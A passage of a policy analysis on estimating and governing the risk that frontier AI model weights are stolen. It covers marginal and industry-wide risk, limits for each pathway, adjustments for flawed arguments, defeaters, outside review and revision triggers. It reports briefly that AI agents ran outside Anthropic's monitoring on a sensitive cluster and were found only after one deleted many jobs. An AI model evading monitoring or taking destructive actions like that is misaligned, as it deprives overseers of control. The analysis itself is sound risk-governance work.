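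A reader can't turn "significantly" into a limit without a baseline. The bioterrorism paper's 0.15% a year can serve as an example. A theft probability of 2% and a K of 1 in 1,000 would raise it to 0.152%, which few people would call significant. With Ashby's 18% and a K of 1 in 100, the risk would more than double, to 0.33%. But 2% with a K of 1 in 100 would raise it by about 13%, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that is significant. In its February report, Anthropic gave a proportional increase of 50% or more as an example of a "very large" increase, though it was discussing sabotage by AI models. The threshold for a significant increase is presumably lower.

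The standard also becomes easier to meet as the world gets more dangerous. If "significant" meant a tenth of the baseline, theft could add up to 0.015 percentage points to a baseline of 0.15%, but up to 0.1 points to a baseline of 1%. A fixed limit such as 1 in 50,000 doesn't have this problem.

In February, Anthropic judged that it met the standard for known weapons. For new weapons, it concluded that its models lacked the relevant abilities, so the stricter security recommendation did not yet apply. The second argument depends entirely on K, so it would fail as soon as a model became capable enough, even if Anthropic's security stayed the same.

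### Marginal and industry-wide risk

Anthropic reports two kinds of risk. The marginal risk is what its models add to the risk from other developers' models. The absolute, or industry-wide, risk is what the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. The two can differ greatly for theft, because a thief needs only one copy of one capable model.

Six developers with equally dangerous models, each with a 2% theft probability and a K of 1 in 1,000, would each stay within the illustrative limit of 1 in 50,000 for theft. Their combined risk would be about 1 in 8,300, which exceeds the limit of 1 in 10,000 meant to cover every kind of catastrophe. If the 1 in 10,000 limit were meant for the whole industry, each developer's theft allowance would be a sixth as large, and its theft probability would have to stay below about 0.33%.

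Marginal risk can make a developer with terrible security look slightly safer if everybody else's security is terrible too. Suppose that only the first theft does any damage. If six developers each have a 2% probability of theft, the sixth raises the chance of at least one theft from 9.6% to 11.4%, or by 1.8 percentage points. If they each have a 50% probability, the sixth raises it from 96.9% to 98.4%, or by only 1.6 points. All six could then truthfully claim that their own contribution was small.

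Marginal risk still matters, because if five rivals will keep their poorly guarded models whatever happens, a sixth developer can't protect the world much by withdrawing its own. Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because of this problem. The earlier version committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic now worries that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful will set the pace of development.

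The new policy sets conditions on the marginal-risk argument. If Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. For theft, the safest practice is to publish both the marginal and the industry-wide risk and compare the limit with the industry-wide figure.

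### One in 20,000 to one in 50

In February 2026, Anthropic described a chain of events in which a well-resourced group tries to design an unprecedented biological or chemical weapon, succeeds, and the weapon is then used or escapes. It called each step plausible and the whole sequence highly unlikely. By August, Anthropic had put numbers on this threat, one of its most uncertain.

According to thezvi's account of the August figures, Anthropic estimates a 1–10% chance that each threat actor makes an attempt and a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds. If an attempt succeeds, the chance that somebody uses or accidentally releases the weapon is 5–20% per decade. The overall estimates range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade.

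Multiplying the low ends gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 200,000. Multiplying the high ends gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 500. Anthropic's range is ten times higher at both ends, which would make sense if it assumed about ten threat actors. That number is only inferred from the arithmetic, and thezvi asks how many actors there are supposed to be. The number of actors matters as much as any of the percentages, since twenty instead of ten would double the risk.

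The range is about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 per year. If a regulator applied the illustrative limit of 1 in 10,000 a year to this threat, the low estimate would be 20 times below the limit and the high one 20 times above it. The figures therefore can't show whether the risk is acceptable. Unlike a rating of "low", however, they do show how much the experts would have to learn before anyone could tell.

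thezvi is suspicious of arguments that multiply several unlikely steps, and considers these probabilities too low. In February, Anthropic itself cited credible evidence of secret weapons programmes, so the first step may already be happening. Cox's objection to multiplying averages applies here too, since a group that expects to succeed is more likely to try. Suppose that nine actors each have a 1% chance of trying and a 1% chance of succeeding if they do, while a tenth has a 50% chance of each. The averages are both 5.9%, well inside Anthropic's ranges. With a 10% chance of use, multiplying the averages gives a risk of about 1 in 290 per decade for the ten actors. Adding up the actors separately gives 1 in 40, which is above the top of Anthropic's range.

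Theft has the same structure, so a developer could treat it the same way. The second column below gives Anthropic's figures with the inferred number of actors, and the third gives invented figures for theft.

| Step | New weapons | Theft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of actors | About 10 | 10 |
| Each actor tries | 1–10% | 5–50% |
| An attempt succeeds | 1–10% | 10–50% |
| Success leads to catastrophe | 5–20% | 0.01–1% |
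| Total per decade | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 40 |

The range for theft spans a factor of 5,000, compared with 400 for new weapons. Most of the difference comes from the last step, K. The first two steps are no harder to estimate than their counterparts for weapons. The first step in each case depends on the secret intentions of governments and other well-resourced groups. For the second step, a developer can test its own defences but can't test a foreign weapons programme. If Anthropic can publish a range for new weapons, uncertainty alone doesn't justify leaving theft at "very challenging".

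A developer that adds theft to its total risk must avoid counting the same catastrophe twice. If a state steals a model and uses it to design a new virus, the event falls under both theft and weapons. The developer can either give theft its own entry and exclude stolen models from the weapons estimate, or include theft as one route to each kind of catastrophe.

### When the worst case decides everything

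Another difficulty is that including H, the harm, makes the total depend heavily on guesses about the rarest outcomes. With a theft probability of 2%, a K of 1 in 1,000 and 1.4 million deaths per catastrophe, theft causes 28 expected deaths a year. If one in a thousand of these catastrophes would kill all eight billion people, that adds 160 expected deaths a year, so this one guess affects the total far more than everything the developer knows about its security. Anyone who also counts future generations can make the total as large as they like, and then no theft probability above zero is low enough.

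thezvi reports that Anthropic considers human extinction from a pathogen alone implausible, while expecting that a new weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. "Implausible" doesn't settle the arithmetic, because one in a thousand is implausible too.

The best reply is to set a separate probability limit for each of several levels of harm, rather than adding all the harm into one expected value. A regulator might accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an event that kills a million people, but only a 1 in 10 million chance of one that kills a billion. The guess about extinction then affects only the limit for the worst events. Britain's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues use as an example, similarly keeps likelihood and impact separate by plotting one against the other for each threat.

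Nobody could show that a developer meets a limit of 1 in 10 million, though. For the worst events, a regulator would do better to copy the aviation rule about single failures and require specific defences whatever the estimated probability. It could insist, for example, that no employee can copy the weights alone.

### Separate limits for each pathway

Even a correct total can hide a rise in the risk from one source. Suppose a developer's yearly risk consists of 6 in 100,000 from misuse of its service, 2 in 100,000 from theft and 1 in 100,000 from everything else. Better filters then cut the risk from misuse to 2 in 100,000, while attackers' new tools raise the risk from theft to 6 in 100,000. The total is still 9 in 100,000, below the limit of 1 in 10,000, although the risk from theft has tripled.

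This kind of shift is likely because better filters can also make theft more attractive. A separate limit of 2 in 100,000 for theft would force the developer to respond to the change.

An overall risk rating can miss a major gap in safeguards. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known biological weapons "very low" while its bioweapon filters were off for outside contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats that gap as the most serious disclosure in the August report, ahead of the higher rating for misalignment and the unreleased Model 2. Because Anthropic didn't know about the gap, separate limits for each pathway would have helped only if someone had to measure each pathway regularly to show that it was within its limit.

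Separate limits can also waste money. If Ashby could halve the risk from misuse for $1 million but needs $50 million to cut the last few per cent of theft risk, a rigid limit forces it to pay for the less cost-effective improvement. A regulator can allow some trading between pathways, provided that the developer publishes the change before relying on it, gives its reasons, and never exceeds a fixed ceiling for any one pathway. With a ceiling of 4 in 100,000 for theft, Ashby could use the risk reduction from its filters to offset a doubling of the theft risk, but not a tripling.

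## How much confidence the number deserves

A theft probability is the result of an argument, and the argument may be wrong. Larkfield's 3% is right only if its list of attackers is complete, its test results are accurate and nobody made a mistake in the spreadsheet. The range of its five specialists' answers, from 0.5% to 12%, doesn't account for such errors, because all five worked from the same description of the defences. If Larkfield forgot to mention a copy of the weights, all five answers are probably too low.

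### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to allow for such mistakes when estimating the risk of rare catastrophes. Applied to theft, let X mean that a theft occurs and A that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The argument supplies only P(X | A). Suppose it yields 1%, there is a 10% chance that it is flawed, and the chance of theft would be 30% if it were. The overall figure is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 3.9%. More than three quarters of that comes from the possibility of a flaw.

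The next table keeps the 30% and varies the other two inputs.

| Theft probability if the argument is sound | Overall, with a 10% chance of a flaw | Overall, with a 1% chance of a flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 12% | 10.2% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| 0.01% | 3.0% | 0.3% |

If a developer cuts its claimed probability of theft from 1% to 0.01%, a reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed should lower the overall figure only from 3.9% to 3.0%. Halving the chance of a flaw would lower the overall figure more, even if the claim stayed at 1%.

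This limits how small a theft probability anyone can credibly claim. If one theft in a hundred leads to catastrophe, a regulator might require a theft probability below 0.2% a year. With the same 30% chance of theft if the argument is flawed, even an argument that puts the probability at zero would meet that limit only if its chance of being flawed were below 1 in 150. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. A company's assessment of its own security is unlikely to be much more reliable than those papers.

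Physicists have made far bolder claims. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole. An error somewhere in the reasoning is vastly more likely than that, so the risk depends almost entirely on how reliable the reasoning is.

The correction can lower an estimate as well as raise it. Ashby's theft probability is 18%, and a flaw in that estimate might mean Ashby overestimated its attackers. But almost any alternative to a very low estimate is higher.

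The 30% also needs a justification, because a critic could get any result by choosing a different figure. The illustrative record of 15 company-years without a theft provides a rough check. If only half of all thefts become known, that record is consistent with a yearly probability of up to 33%, so 30% is near the top of the plausible range. The other input, the chance of a flaw, is just as rough. If it could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, and the chance of theft given a flaw anywhere from 10% to 50%, the overall figure lies between about 1.5% and 11%, so publishing it as "3.9%" would be misleading.

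### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is sound by asking separately whether its theory is adequate, whether its model is adequate given the theory, and whether its calculations are correct. If Ashby is 97% sure of its theory, 94% sure of its model and 99% sure of its calculations, multiplying these gives about a 90% chance that the argument is sound and about a 10% chance that it has a flaw.

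The theory includes assumptions the field takes for granted, such as that a thief can't read a properly encrypted file. Faisal reports that on 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Anyone whose safety case relied on encryption to protect stored weights would have had to re-examine that assumption, which they may never have written down.

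A model can fail by leaving something out, as Ashby's did when its table had no row for insiders. Calculation errors are common too. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in everyday use.

A second argument helps if it doesn't depend on the same assumptions. Suppose two independent arguments both give a risk of 1%, and each has a 10% chance of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed is 1%, so the overall figure falls from 3.9% to 1.3%. But if the second argument has a 50% chance of being flawed when the first is, both are flawed 5% of the time and the overall figure is about 2.5%. Ashby could compare its stage-by-stage estimate with an outside forecast for the whole industry. Having a second team redo the calculation from the same incident log would catch arithmetic errors but not errors in the log.

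### Looking for defeaters

In safety cases, a defeater is a reason that an argument could fail. Specialists search for defeaters and record each one beside the claim it threatens. The author then has to rule out the defeater, change the claim, or leave the defeater in the safety case as an acknowledged doubt. Here is part of such a record for Ashby's claim that its staff have a 10% chance each day of noticing that someone is copying the weights. The results are invented.

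| Possible defeater | What it would mean | Check | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large transfers went unnoticed last year | The claim is false | Search the stored traffic records | None found |
| Staff knew when the tests would take place | The tests don't support the claim | Repeat them without warning | Daily detection falls to 6% |
| A fault that silences the alarm also stops the log | The records can't be trusted | Silence each alarm on purpose and inspect the log | Not yet checked |

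If the daily chance of detection were 6%, about 24% of thieves would finish the 23 days of copying, up from 9%. The success probability for OC4 operations would rise from 3% to 8%, and Ashby's theft probability from 18% to 26%. Ashby therefore has to change that probability as well as record the doubt.

The unchecked defeater resembles a real failure. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that turned off Anthropic's biological weapons filters for its contractors also turned off the log of flagged requests. Requests that would have revealed the problem therefore never reached a reviewer.

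ai.rud.is describes another incident, in which AI agents ran outside Anthropic's monitoring on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff found out only because one agent deleted a large number of jobs. An agent that quietly copied files would have left no such sign. The strength of a claim that "we have seen no suspicious copying" therefore depends on how much of the activity somebody would have seen.

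### Should confidence have a number?

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, the 2025 paper on residual risk, tests a method called Assurance 2.0 on an argument that a model cannot help much with cyberattacks. It concludes that quantifying confidence is difficult, but that trying to can improve the safety case. It also proposes a way to decide which defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) to investigate first, because a developer could list hundreds.

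Much of the difficulty is in combining confidence in separate claims. Suppose Ashby's safety case depends on 20 claims and Ashby is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only 36%. If Ashby merges them into ten broader claims, again with 95% confidence in each, the result rises to 60% even though its security is unchanged, so the calculation favors vague claims. It also assumes that any false claim defeats the whole case, when an error in one claim might barely change the theft probability. Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, reviewed the proposed techniques for calculating confidence in 2017 and showed that these techniques can give implausible results.

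Refusing to use any number also has a drawback, because a list of open defeaters doesn't show how serious each one is. A safety case with 12 trivial defeaters may be stronger than one with three serious ones. Instead of multiplying probabilities for 20 claims, Ashby could give one rough probability that the whole argument is seriously wrong, then state how much each open defeater would change the theft probability if it proved true. Readers who disagree with the rough figure can put their own into the formula.

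### The December 2026 dispute

The *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3. It quoted Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, as saying that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic disputed the characterisation and, according to Faisal, answered that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

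Lack of access could have made the ratings too low, if RAND missed defences that Anthropic keeps secret, or too high, because an outsider wouldn't have known about something like the disabled filters. Anthropic's answer is a good reason to be less confident in the ratings, but not evidence that the true level is higher.

Both sides may be right, because RAND's level 3 is meant to stop insiders with significant access, while Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover insiders who can reach the systems that process the weights. A company could therefore fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of RAND's level 3. The two sides also don't seem to disagree about states, since Anthropic excludes states' most advanced attacks from its standard.

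To settle a disagreement about the level, the parties would first have to agree on what it means. If it means having the measures on RAND's list, an auditor with access could check each one, including whether authorised staff can copy the weights out through the ordinary software interface and whether there are two independent layers of security. The auditor could also replace "just below" with the number of missing measures. But if level 3 means that the company would probably stop a crime syndicate, the audit wouldn't settle whether the company meets it, because RAND doesn't define "likely thwart" as a probability.

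Settling a disagreement about a probability can take many tests. Suppose Larkfield gives a crime syndicate a 2% chance of success and a critic says 15%. A red team as capable as the syndicate would have to fail about 21 times in a row before its record was 19 times as likely on Larkfield's figure as on the critic's. A success on the first attempt would be 7.5 times as likely on the critic's figure as on Larkfield's. Larkfield can narrow the disagreement with less effort by asking which parts of the two estimates differ.

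| Stage | Larkfield | Critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Getting into the network | 40% | 50% |
| Reaching the weights from there | 25% | 40% |
| Copying them without anyone stopping it | 20% | 75% |
| All three | 2% | 15% |

Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from the copying stage. Larkfield can test this stage by simulating a copying attempt with a harmless file of the same size. If its staff stop three independent, realistic attempts in a row, that result is about 33 times as likely under Larkfield's figure as under the critic's. If the critic then accepted a 20% chance that copying succeeds, their estimate for the whole attack would be 4%, and the two sides' estimates would differ by a factor of two.

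A successful break-in also gives evidence about particular stages of a theft. Rao (2026) reports in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that participants in a bug-hunting programme used Anthropic's model to get into OpenAI's product in September 2026. Breaking into a product isn't the same as reaching the weights behind it, so an analyst should raise the estimated probability of getting in but leave the estimate for copying the weights unchanged until there is evidence about copying.

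### What outsiders can see

RAND's lack of access is a general problem, because some of the evidence behind a theft estimate would help a thief. An intelligence agency could do little with a published statement that OC4 operations have a 3% to 10% chance of success, but much more with the name of a log that nobody reads. Anthropic's policy allows it to redact its risk reports for public safety, legal reasons, privacy and the protection of intellectual property. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists, and the contents page of its February report lists an untitled, wholly redacted appendix just before the one on weight security.

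Commercial secrecy can remove as much evidence from a published assessment as security does. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations who had seen it remained unsure what to make of it.

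A confidential review still lets someone outside the company examine the evidence. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. It wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. Its policy also lets reviewers publish criticism, including of the redactions, as long as they don't disclose the confidential details.

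The policy requires a full outside review only if a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic considers a report significantly redacted if readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. A heavily redacted theft estimate for a model below the threshold wouldn't trigger the requirement, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review. The policy also asks for reviewers with experience in testing dangerous AI capabilities, but a theft estimate needs people who know how burglars, spies and disgruntled employees operate.

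Payment also weakens confidence in the number, because an evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to choose the lower of two defensible risk estimates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. There are no standards yet for this work.

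Government evaluators would have an advantage over any private reviewer because they may know which foreign agencies are attacking AI companies and how. Rosen argued that the companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialist help (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Such assessments would improve the estimate of λ, the expected number of attempts. However, the public would have to take the result on trust, and a government that relies on a company's models may be reluctant to publish a damaging figure about that company.

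Publishing a range is the least burdensome option, and it lets anyone compare companies or track one company's estimate from year to year. A range alone proves little because readers can't inspect its inputs. It works best alongside a confidential review in which the reviewer publishes a separate range. If Larkfield reports 1% to 6% and its reviewer reports 4% to 15%, the public learns how much they disagree but not which control the reviewer distrusts. RAND and Anthropic could have conducted their dispute this way.

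### False precision and false vagueness

Critics of numerical claims can fairly object that "3%" looks like a measurement. Readers may remember the figure after they forget the assumptions behind it. Developers also have many ways to lower it without making theft less likely. Larkfield could report the median instead of the mean, recruit optimistic specialists or define theft narrowly, and could defend each choice. Its engineers might then spend their time lowering the estimate instead of improving the defences.

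Stating a risk in words takes the same judgements as stating it in numbers, but makes them harder to inspect. The contents page of Anthropic's August report lists the claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Beneath it are four supporting claims, two rated "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Combining these into "very unlikely" took a judgement. It may be reasonable if the four claims rest on separate evidence, but if they share a weakness, they might support "unlikely" at most. With numbers, the writers would have had to choose between these two assumptions, and readers could have checked the choice.

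Risks still need to be estimated when there is little data. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either. Because doing nothing is also a choice, risk managers often have to derive imprecise and contested probabilities from experts' qualitative assessments.

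This reply justifies rough numbers but not precise ones, and it doesn't remove the incentive to bias them. A developer can report a range, round its endpoints, and commit to a method before seeing the results. If the developer can't give a reason to prefer 3% to 10%, it should publish both.

### Controls, a range and triggers

Since auditors can check controls but not probabilities, a developer can put both in the same claim, as the five industries that Touzet and colleagues compared already do. Larkfield's version might begin with four controls for an outside auditor to test every quarter:

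- No employee can copy the weights alone.
- A hardware limit applies to all data leaving the machines that hold them.
- Staff search every storage system for stray copies once a month.
- An outside team stages an unannounced copying attempt once a quarter.

The five specialists' answers average 4.5%. Allowing for a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 30% chance of theft if it is, raises this to about 7%. The same adjustment raises the lowest answer from 0.5% to about 3% and the highest from 12% to about 14%. Larkfield, which first published a figure of 3%, would then state a theft probability for 2027 of 3% to 14%, with 7% as its best estimate.

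The controls and the probability range must remain separate commitments. If an auditor finds that one person can copy the weights, Larkfield has broken its commitment on controls, even if its specialists still put the probability of theft at 7%. If attackers improve, Larkfield has to raise its estimate, even if it passes every audit.

Finally, Larkfield lists the events that oblige it to revise the range. The deadlines are illustrations.

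| Event | What Larkfield must re-estimate | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A required control fails an audit | Every stage that depends on the control | 7 days |
| Staff find a copy of the weights in an unapproved place | The whole theft probability | 7 days |
| A staged copying attempt succeeds | The chance that copying goes unnoticed | 14 days |
| Researchers break a form of encryption that protects the weights | Every stage that relies on it, and the number of attempts if thieves now want the model more | 14 days |
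| Officials report a new kind of state attack on a comparable target | The number and success of OC4 and OC5 operations | 30 days |

An event of the last kind occurred just as the dispute over the ratings began. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) reports that American officials suspect hackers tied to China of breaching several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. The hackers allegedly used Artex, an AI tool that can automate attacks on multiple organisations. This doesn't show that anyone attacked an AI developer. But if such tools raised OC4 attempts on Ashby from two to four a year and their chance of success from 3% to 5%, Ashby's theft probability would rise from 18% to 29%.

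A trigger needs a consequence, or a developer could ignore it. If Larkfield misses a deadline, its claim should lapse, and the regulator should treat the model as having no theft estimate. When Larkfield revises the range, it should keep the old range public beside the new one and explain the change. The public can then see whether a company revises promptly after good news but slowly after bad news.
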